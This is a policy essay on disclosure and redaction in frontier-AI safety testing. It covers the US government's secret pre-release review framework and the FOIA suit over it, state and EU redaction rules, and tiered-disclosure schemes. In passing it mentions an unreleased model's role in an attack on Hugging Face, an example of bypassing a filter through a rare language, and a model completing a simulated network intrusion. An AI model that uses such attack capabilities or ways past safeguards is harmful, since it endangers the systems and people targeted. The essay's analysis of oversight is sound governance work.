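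For the time argument to hold, the restriction must also end, or at least loosen as defences improve. A developer could say in advance what would lead it to widen access, and publish how it chooses users and how rejected applicants can appeal. None of that would help an attacker, but it would let an overseer see whether the developer was still protecting the public or had begun to protect its own advantage.

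## What happened when the US government kept its review rules secret?

In 2026 the US government set up a system for reviewing frontier models before release and showed the rules only to participating companies. Safety, civil-liberties and free-market groups objected, and a nonprofit sued to obtain the text of the rules. None of them asked for details that would help an attacker, so the case is a useful test of whether the rules themselves need to be secret.

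### The order and the missing framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, the order gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process for setting the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials also had to create a voluntary framework, which the order did not classify. Under the framework, a developer would ask the government whether its model was covered. If it was, the developer would give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company received the model. Selected "trusted partners" could then receive it before the public did.

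The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The intelligence agency has reportedly used Mythos itself.

According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the order rules out mandatory licensing, and officials had earlier considered a 90-day review. The summary also warns that companies may feel they have little choice, since refusing could bring national-security scrutiny. Anthropic soon came under government pressure. On 12 June, a Commerce Department export-control directive led to the worldwide suspension of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within 90 minutes. A few unnamed trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 first, and Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June.

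On 3 August a White House official said the framework had met its 1 August deadline but would not describe it. The official told Axios that the fact that something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). The next day officials went through the text with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies in the process would get the details. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that officials nevertheless told the companies they planned a public event to promote the framework.

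### What reporters found out

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. They told Axios, for *Inside Trump's AI framework*, that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. They also said the framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies would review the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them. "Employees" would have limited access during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, which would matter because an unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

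The framework excludes open models and, according to the same sources, includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them after release. That would exempt the Chinese models that worried Washington most. But The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) suggested that officials might still include open models. Developers of open models couldn't tell whether to welcome the exemption. It would spare them a review, but customers might come to prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. Semafor also reported a worry that closed-model companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

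The review results are secret too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish them or say who took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". OpenAI had rated that model's cyber risk as critical, but the public's only account of how the review went came from the company.

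The government had previously published some findings through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its main testing unit. In June, officials told the center to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Five months later, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the center, by then renamed, had still not resumed publishing. Former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. People worried about political interference could not compare the center's findings with the government's decisions, because neither were public.

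Protect Democracy (2026) gave the court an article that makes a more practical complaint. According to the article, companies would learn how their own models scored, but many of the security staff who protect critical infrastructure would not, even though they could use a warning about a new hacking ability. Outside evaluators also can't tell whether the government tests for the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack, so they may repeat its work or leave the same gaps.

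### Twenty-eight groups ask for the text

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to the president asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and CDT led the effort. The signatories listed in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) rarely campaign together. They include the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute, as well as Public Citizen, Common Cause, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the Alliance for Secure AI. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) links the growing pressure to the Hugging Face attack and the release of Astra.

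The groups wanted to see the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". They argued that Congress needed the text to write good laws, and that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench them and encourage regulatory capture. Ayres and Braithwaite had the same worry about capture.

They did not ask the government to publish its tests or the results of its reviews, or to give anyone else access to the models. They accepted that the government might withhold "some portions" for confidentiality or national security. They also did not say whether the review should be compulsory, how strict it should be, or whether it should cover open models.

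### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, had already gone to court. On 7 August it asked four federal agencies for six categories of records under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to government records unless an exemption applies. In its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), the group asked the agencies to release any parts of the records they did not have to withhold. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied that it would need more than the usual 20 days.

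Protect Democracy sued for the records on 1 September (No. 26-3064) and asked to have them by the end of the month. It argued that new models were coming out every few weeks, so a ruling at the normal pace would come after the government had made several more decisions. Congress also had to decide soon whether to renew legal protections that the government said it needed for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws created under the same order. The White House had launched GOLD EAGLE in July without naming any participants.

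The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The government still released nothing, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. In a letter of 30 October, the cyber director's office said on behalf of all four agencies that it was withholding every record it had found, 30 of them, totalling 60 pages. It attached an index, which has to describe each withheld record without revealing what is in it. Protect Democracy posted both documents, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the details:

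| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Its only record on the legal authority for the two programmes is the draft order, so the public still doesn't know what law the government relies on.

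Exemption 1 protects classified national-security information. The government says that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". This seems to conflict with what an official implied in August, that the text was unclassified. The government may have classified it since, or the official may have spoken imprecisely.

Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. The act might cover what companies told the government, but it is less obvious why it would cover rules that the government wrote.

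Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and the government says it drew up the lists of trusted partners from customer lists it had received in confidence. This exemption seems to fit best of the four, since few companies want their rivals to see who their customers are.

Exemption 5 protects internal advice, including staff discussions, communications with the president and conversations with lawyers. The draft order plausibly qualifies because it includes legal discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department. The framework is a harder case because it was finished and companies had already seen it. But the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, has said the presidential part of the exemption covers documents that reflect the president's decision-making and that he believes should stay confidential. The government may argue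 that this part covers the framework. The Freedom of the Press Foundation says agencies routinely use the staff-discussion part to hide embarrassing information, although they are free to release such records.

In these cases, according to a summary of the law by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, a judge reviews the refusal afresh and interprets the exemptions narrowly, and the agency has to justify withholding each record. Judges often defer to the government on national security. But under the standard in the D.C. Circuit's opinion, an agency can't win on its own explanation if other evidence in the record contradicts it, so the August remark could matter a good deal. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

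Congress may be the first to get the framework's text. Democrats won both houses in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). From January, the chairs could subpoena the framework. Representative Lori Trahan is also reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to put oversight of frontier models in a civilian agency, where she says it "can be seen and questioned".

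### Do the rules need to be secret?

According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House says parts of the evaluation have to stay secret because national-security tests can contain classified information. This is a good argument for keeping the tests themselves secret, because a realistic test of whether a model can break into a power company has to include a way of breaking in.

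The Cato Institute accepts that argument but not the conclusion that the whole framework must be secret. It wants to restrict only details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. It sees no reason to hide the meaning of "covered model" or "state of the art", or the criteria the government uses to judge a model. Without this information, Cato argues, outsiders can't tell whether a company got its approval on the merits or through political connections, and they can't evaluate a decision to block a model either.

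Cato is right about most of what has leaked. Knowing that the government reviews closed, state-of-the-art models doesn't help anyone break into a network. Yet the government says it can't release any part of the seven pages. OpenAI published 37 pages on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks later, including why its safeguards had failed, and METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. If companies and evaluators can write publicly about a real attack, the government can probably publish at least the definitions in its rulebook.

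The government has better reasons to keep some of the withheld information secret. A foreign intelligence service could use an exact description of where models are stored during a review and who has access to them. Hackers could learn from the names of the trusted partners which organisations hold a model that nobody else can get. Officials could redact the security arrangements and publish the criteria for choosing partners, then name the partners once the model is on general sale. Protect Democracy suspects favouritism and wants the names sooner. If officials waited, it could not object in time, though it could still expose any favouritism afterwards.

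The classified threshold is the most difficult part because it is a rule that determines which models the government reviews, yet it depends on a secret test. The common argument for secrecy, that it stops companies from training a model to score just below the threshold, is weak here because the government may share the threshold with developers, according to Axios. Publishing it might still reveal to a rival country which abilities Washington fears most. Laws in California, New York and Illinois avoid the problem by using computing power instead, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). Computing power is a cruder guide to danger, but any company can work out whether it is covered.

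The government kept something back in all five categories, but its critics asked for much less than that:

| What can be secret | What the government withheld | What its critics asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The framework and the threshold | The framework; Cato also wants clear definitions |
| Headline finding | The results of its reviews | Cato objects that nobody publishes them |
| Methods and evidence | The classified benchmark | Cato wants the criteria but not the sensitive details |
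| Hazardous detail | Whatever the tests contain | Nothing |
| Model | Early access, except for trusted partners | Protect Democracy wants the partners' names and how they were chosen |

Protect Democracy told the court that it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The 28 groups had made a similar concession about sensitive passages. Both could therefore demand openness without first deciding what counts as a hazard.

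The narrowness of the request also explains how such different groups could sign one letter. The Next Web observes that they agree on process, not substance. ARI wants federal rules that bind the companies, and argued that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, by contrast, fears that the government is building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Both groups need to see the text of the rules to make their case.

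If the government publishes the framework, ARI may well find it too weak and R Street too strict. A dispute over who may see the classified benchmark or the evidence behind a result would test their agreement more. Safety testers and civil-liberties groups already disagree about this, but this case did not require them to answer the question.

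## Who decides what is blacked out of a published safety report?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make AI developers publish the kind of information the federal government kept private. Large developers must publish their safety rules and summarize their test results for new models. They may black out parts of these documents, and in all three states the company first decides what to remove. In the European Union, the regulator gets a fuller version than the public does, but the company also edits the public version.

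### What developers have to publish

California acted first, in September 2025, and the other two states copied much of its wording. The law, which appears in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Each company must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects the weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of models it uses in-house. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. When it deploys a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

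New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate is slightly more demanding than California's law because companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

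Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Its main addition is a mandatory annual audit by an independent outside auditor, which neither of the other states requires (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York legislators considered audits but left them out of the final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

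All three laws make the rules and the main finding public, but they require very little disclosure of the methods and evidence. Since a transparency report need only contain summaries, a company can leave out evidence without redacting anything. It could report that a human uplift study put its model below the threshold for biological risk, and not mention that only a dozen people took part. Readers would not know that anything was missing, and the company would not have to explain the omission. The laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

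Companies already leave out evidence of this kind. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies in their 2025 index adequately disclosed how much a model's training data overlapped with the tests used to score it. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a good score comes from ability or from memorizing the tests.

The laws also cover a narrow set of dangers, which they call catastrophic risks. These are risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The laws would not help a civil-rights group that wants to see a company's tests for discrimination.

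The definition has two exceptions that matter to the wider dispute. Companies may ignore the risk from information already available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This is a version of the marginal-risk test, but stricter than the one Kapoor and colleagues proposed, because a company can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's model that gives the same answer. Companies may also ignore the risk from lawful activity of the federal government, so their transparency reports need not address concerns about what an intelligence agency might lawfully do with a powerful model.

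### Models that never go on sale

A company must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to someone outside the company. A restricted release usually counts as deployment. If a developer gives a model to a few approved banks so that they can find flaws in their own software, it is making the model available for use and must publish a report. It doesn't have to publish one if it gives the model to an outsider mainly for evaluation.

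If Anthropic or OpenAI keeps its strongest models for internal use, as their staff have reportedly discussed, the public will learn much less. The company's framework must still explain how it manages internal use in general. But the company sends summaries of its risk assessments to a state office, normally every three months, and these summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The office must also limit which of its staff can read them.

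Reports of serious incidents are also confidential. A developer has 15 days to report one in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The public gets an annual report with anonymized, combined information. California's first is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois' by January 2029. Because so few companies are at the frontier, readers may be able to guess which one had an accident, but they won't be able to check whether its published framework should have prevented it.

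### What developers may black out

California lets a developer make redactions "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. The developer may also redact whatever another law requires it to keep secret. New York and Illinois use the same list, which does not include avoiding embarrassment or lawsuits.

The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version. This is better than an unexplained black bar, but the developer has to explain only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". A company might say that even describing the missing passage would help an attacker, and for a dangerous passage that may be correct. An attacker could learn where to start from a note reading "a way past the filter using a rare language". But the company decides how much explanation is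 safe, so it can use the same exception to avoid explaining a redaction with a weaker justification.

The laws also don't specify how detailed the explanation must be. One company might give a reason for each redaction, while another might include only a sentence at the front saying that it removed sensitive material. Outsiders learned more from the US government's index of the records it withheld from Protect Democracy than they would from such a sentence.

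Developers must keep the unredacted text for five years. That helps investigators and courts after a disaster, but a company could then discard the original while people are still using the model. A 2025 New York State Senate bill would have made developers keep the full version of their safety rules for as long as the model was deployed plus five years, but the final act requires only the five years.

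None of the three states requires the developer to send officials the full version of its framework or transparency report. California and New York don't give any other outsider a right to see it either, though officials might obtain it during an investigation. In Illinois, the auditor sees it.

### What the public will learn from the Illinois audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer in Illinois to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the material she reasonably needs, including unredacted copies of everything the company published. The company may require her to read the material on company premises, restrict her notes and bind her to confidentiality.

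Her report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material failures and the company's reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain their methods and what kinds of information they saw. These requirements cover much of what an audit card would contain. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

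The company again does the redacting. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the act that contains the redaction rule, so she could reasonably conclude that the company had blacked out things it had no right to hide. The company would then redact the report containing that criticism. It couldn't lawfully black out the criticism just because it was embarrassing, but the state would have trouble catching a company that did, because the attorney general and the emergency-management agency can request access to the report only "with redactions". Oddly, the act also exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public-records requests, although it never requires the company to give the state one.

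A good audit result will also mean only that the auditor found the company had followed the act, which includes following its own framework. She isn't required to judge whether the framework is strict enough or to test the model herself, so a company that promises little can pass easily.

### How Europe divides the information

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, and its safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. They can use the code or some other means to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Markus Anderljung, whose paper with Kolt proposed sending findings to officials and experts but not the public, is listed as a vice-chair in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

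The chapter divides information in a similar way. A company that signs the code sends its full framework, and a report on each covered model, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. The company publishes only summaries, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. It may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the code doesn't require it to explain the removals.

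European officials can therefore compare the two versions, which American state officials usually can't. They have also had stronger powers since 2 August 2026, when the Commission became able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. But readers outside the Commission learn less about what is missing than readers in California do.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
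|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force | Starts January 2027 | Signed; frameworks and audits start in 2028 | In use; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Rules | Published | Published | Published | Summary, where needed |
| Test results | Summary | Summary | Summary | Summary, where needed |
| Grounds for removal | Trade secrets, company cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same | Same | Protecting safeguards and commercial information |
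| Must the company explain? | Yes, as far as is safe | Yes, as far as is safe | Yes, as far as is safe | No |
| Who gets the full version? | Nobody automatically | Nobody automatically | The auditor | The AI Office |

It is too early to tell whether the code has made companies more open. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed it scored slightly higher on their index than those that hadn't. Most of the difference came from matters such as usage policies rather than risk testing. Companies that were already more open may also have been more likely to sign.

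### What companies have promised

The leading developers had published safety policies before any of these laws, and each policy leaves the company much choice about what to disclose. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, commits the company to publishing regular risk reports, with redactions. In its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead with major releases, but it could redact or summarize these to protect safety or its intellectual property. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relied more on private warnings. The company would "aim" to tell the appropriate government authorities if a model reached a danger threshold and posed a serious risk that the company hadn't dealt with.

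The state laws make such policies more important, because a company can now be fined for breaking its own. But readers may learn very little from a policy even when all of it is public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best-scoring company on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

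Many of the policies say that the company "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often can't predict what a company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. They scored what companies wrote, so a company may behave better or worse than its policy.

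Some companies had also weakened their commitments without a clear justification. The duty to publish reasons for a material change should make that harder to do quietly. It gives critics something specific to dispute, even though the reasons don't have to be good.

### Three reasons behind the same black bar

Suppose a company publishes a report on the biological evaluation described earlier, but blacks out three passages and labels them all "public safety".

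| Hidden passage | Why the company wants to hide it | Do the state laws allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory remedy | It could help someone grow a pathogen | Yes, for public safety |
| How the company trained its filter | A rival could copy the method | Yes, as a trade secret |
| The safety team's request to delay the release | It would look bad in the press and in court | No |

Readers of a redacted report can still compare its main finding with the threshold in the company's published framework, check whether the company did what the framework requires after a model crosses that threshold, and find out how far outside evaluators were involved. The location of a redaction may also be a clue to whether it is justified. A redaction in the account of who approved the release deserves more suspicion than one in the middle of a laboratory procedure, where a safety reason is easy to believe.

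She can't check whether the label is true. A vague label can be honest, as in the second passage, where describing the filter might help both a rival and an attacker. But the two reasons for secrecy justify different treatment. The company could show a trade secret to a regulator under a promise of confidentiality, and the danger from an attacker may end once the company replaces the filter. If the company merges both reasons into one claim about safety, nobody can tell who else could see the passage or when the secrecy should end.

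Although an outside group wrote it, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* has the same limitation, because the companies chose what to remove as confidential. Readers can test METR's argument against the evidence that remains, but they can't judge whether the removed material would have changed their minds, so they have to rely on the few people who saw the original.

### The developers' case for choosing first

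Developers have a good argument for at least proposing the redactions. They know their own systems best, and an official in a state emergency agency might not recognize a sentence that reveals a weakness in a filter. Sending full reports to several governments would also create more copies for a spy or hacker to steal. But Illinois already has a way to reduce the risk of theft. It lets companies require the auditor to read sensitive material on company premises without taking a copy. States could let their own officials inspect reports in the same way.

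Their other argument is that honest assessments expose them to liability. If an assessment says "we are not confident that this safeguard will hold", that sentence could become the main evidence against the company after an accident. The new laws offer little protection. New York's act, for example, adds duties without replacing a company's other legal obligations. Developers can reasonably say that their staff will write less if everything they write may be used against the company.

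Fear of lawsuits is a more convincing reason for confidential reporting than for redaction. The states don't accept it as a ground for blacking anything out, and victims of an accident should be able to learn what the company knew. But if a company writes vaguer reports to avoid lawsuits, neither the public nor the regulator benefits. Giving officials the full report and everyone else a shorter version would protect candour better than giving both the same heavily edited document. Some evaluators have proposed more elaborate tiers of access.

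Even if developers first choose what to redact, somebody else should be able to overrule them, but the state laws make that difficult. An improper redaction could arguably count as a failure to publish a compliant document. But in New York and Illinois only the attorney general can sue over this, and the attorney general usually hasn't seen the redacted text. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Later violations carry fines of up to $3 million each.

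Public-interest groups can't sue under either act. Protect Democracy could take the federal government to court over its secret framework, but the group couldn't use these laws to sue a company that wrongly blacked out part of a safety report. The acts also don't give such groups the regulator's information, which Ayres and Braithwaite wanted them to have along with the regulator's power to sue.

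Employees may be the best check for now. California and Illinois protect staff who work on serious safety incidents if they have good reason to tell the authorities that their employer has broken the state's act. Such an employee could report a "public safety" redaction that they know hides an argument about the release date. New York's act has no such protection.

New York could fix part of the problem without a new law. The office that will run the RAISE Act can make rules under it and can consider requiring companies to publish or report more. It could require companies to label each redaction separately, stating the reason for it and when they will review it. It could also ask to inspect a sample of the hidden passages. These steps would not reveal the laboratory remedy, but they would make it much riskier for a company to hide embarrassing information by claiming that it is hazardous.

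## How would disclosure by tiers work, and has it worked before?

A redacted report comes in two versions, a full one that few people see and a public one with gaps. Tiered disclosure adds at least one more, for readers allowed to see more than the public but not the full report. It appeals to people on both sides of the dispute because the public could get an account of each evaluation while the laboratory remedy stays with people who can act on it. Jackson and colleagues also call for "transparent and tiered disclosure" in their work on AI risk models. Much depends on what the public version contains and who chooses the middle tier's readers.

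### The developers' scheme

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, has published a detailed scheme for reporting biological safety tests, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The Forum based it on discussions with experts and describes it as preliminary thinking across its member firms.

| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The research question, methods in outline, participants' expertise, models tested, sample tasks, main findings and limitations |
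| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | Full threat models (who might cause harm, and by what steps), detailed methods, detailed interpretation, and how testers enhanced the model |
| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, evaluators and security agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets |

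A company that followed the public tier would tell readers more than most companies do now. It would report the level of risk with and without safeguards, how well people did on the same tasks as the model, and whether the study was large enough to detect an effect. It would also publish an example question from each benchmark, with details such as virus names removed.

The Forum's list of what to tell the public about a review leaves out how long the testers had, what access they got and who paid them. The Forum also withholds the detailed methods of human uplift studies from the public, so outsiders could not do the replication that CDT wants. The Hong trial, which the Forum helped to fund, shows that researchers can sometimes publish more than this.

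The experts disagreed about whether to publish the methods that evaluators often use to enhance a model before scoring it, such as giving it software tools or extra training. Many wanted these methods published, but the Forum found too little agreement and put them in the middle, trusted tier. It suggests that evaluators could still tell the public how many hours they spent.

The Forum's general principle is that information should be shared more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so will not create a hazard. The Forum doesn't apply this literally. That would rule out publishing many headline findings, since few people could be confident that a report of a dangerous ability would give nobody a harmful idea. The Forum also suggests that evaluators could share a model's weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

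### A government's scheme and an academic's

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper by Canada's industry department (ISED), starts from the opposite presumption, that evaluators should "maximize transparency" by default and deliberately choose what to hold back. The department wrote it as part of a series by members of an international network of government testing bodies. The paper distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted actors such as governments and independent oversight bodies, and the system's developers or owners.

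ISED would withhold dangerous test questions, techniques for defeating safeguards, and questions that companies might train their models on. An evaluator who withholds questions should still explain how she made and checked them, and could write harmless examples to show what they are like. ISED also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, which the Forum leaves out.

Keivan Navaie, an academic at Lancaster University, designed his scheme for research papers that make claims about safety. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, sets out a "disclosure ladder" with four levels:

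1. The researchers publish the code, data and results.
2. They publish them with the dangerous parts redacted, and record why.
3. They give sensitive material to vetted outsiders who want to repeat or attack the work.
4. They announce at once that they are holding something back, and release it when the risk has fallen.

The last level is a timetable that researchers could combine with any of the others. Navaie compares the scheme to medicine, where companies publish the plan of a drug trial and its side effects but not the recipe for the drug.

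He also gives the decision to a committee that includes the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. The committee must write down who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction would be enough, which level applies, and when to reconsider. If any of these is missing, it should refuse the restriction. Its members sign a public notice that names the kinds of material withheld. Anyone may object that the restriction is too broad, is past its review date or came from a committee that was not independent enough. A second committee, with at least half its members new to the case, then reviews it.

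A company would find it much harder to hide an embarrassing passage under these rules than under the state laws. But the lead researcher sits on the committee that judges her own secrecy, and nobody is required to adopt the scheme. Vetted access is also of little use if nobody wants to check the work. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. He coded the papers alone, and the sample was so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent.

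### Who counts as trusted?

| | Forum | Canadian guidance | Navaie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by | An association of developers | A government department | One academic |
| Presumption | Share widely only if confident it is safe | Publish as much as possible | Publish, with documented exceptions |
| Middle audience | Agencies, developers, researchers, vendors | Governments, evaluation networks, oversight bodies | Vetted replicators and attackers |
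| Who admits people to it | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, though a committee decides what to restrict |
| Appeal | None described | None described | Review by a partly new committee |

None of the three authors identifies a body that would admit or reject applicants, but the two organisations propose roles for their own networks. The Forum suggests that developers could exchange private test questions through it. ISED thinks its network's members are well suited to keeping such questions, and lists those members among the people who could receive techniques for defeating safeguards.

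The Forum's middle tier could include a rival company and a software supplier, but the Forum doesn't mention civil-society groups. A civil-rights group would get only the public version unless somebody chose to count its staff as trusted researchers. ISED's "independent oversight bodies" could include a public-interest overseer, but a government could equally well take the phrase to mean only official watchdogs.

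In practice the developer has made many of these decisions. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, Britain's AISI tested it, but Germany's cybersecurity agency had discussions with the company and no direct access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency had a later model, Mythos 5, but not the newest version, Mythos 5.1, Techzine reported. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) says that Anthropic also declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, which caused concern in the British government. A government body that had access in spring could therefore lose it by autumn, and a small campaigning group would have even less power to insist on access.

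One reason to keep the circle small is that each added recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a document in a given year, independently of the others. With ten recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 per cent. With 50 it is about 39 per cent. A "trusted network" therefore can't simply mean everyone with a respectable employer. The risk of leaks is also a reason to limit each recipient to the parts she needs. The AI Security Institute (AISI) already does this internally. It explains that its staff work in groups with named lists of members and use code names for companies and for each test of an unreleased model.

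### One result and its audiences

The Forum wrote its tiers for biology, but they fit the AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber test of Claude Mythos Preview reasonably well. The test shows how much an evaluator can tell the public about an alarming result. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

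| Audience | What it was told, or would be told in a tiered scheme |
|---|---|
| Public | The completion rates, the main limits of the test, and basic precautions |
| Trusted network | How the testers set up the model, which kinds of step defeated it, and which defences might stop it |
| Anthropic | Detailed records of the attempts, and any weakness in its own safeguards |
| AISI's testing team | All of this, plus the parts of the test that it keeps from developers |

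AISI gave the public enough information to judge the result. Because it reported the number of attempts, readers can work out that 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent. AISI also cautioned that it couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. It advised organisations to install updates, control who has access to their systems and keep logs, which a hospital, for example, could do without knowing the steps of the attack.

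One of the published limitations soon proved useful. Mythos failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers. Without that warning, the failure might have reassured companies. A newer version of Mythos later completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

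AISI added little to the risk of theft by naming the model. Anthropic had already announced that it was withholding the model from general release because of a large increase in its abilities, so thieves and hostile states could already tell it was worth stealing.

The table also shows why an evaluator should ask what each audience needs for its job instead of ranking the audiences from least to most trusted. In a ranking, each higher audience would see everything the lower ones do. Anthropic needs to know about the weaknesses in its safeguards more than anyone, but it should not get all the test questions, for the same reason that SecureBio keeps some of its own private. AISI therefore wants companies to promise not to log its tests. It has also said that it is still working out how to tell a developer about findings that may affect national security, so a government might keep something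 even from the company that built the model.

### When a government closes the public tier

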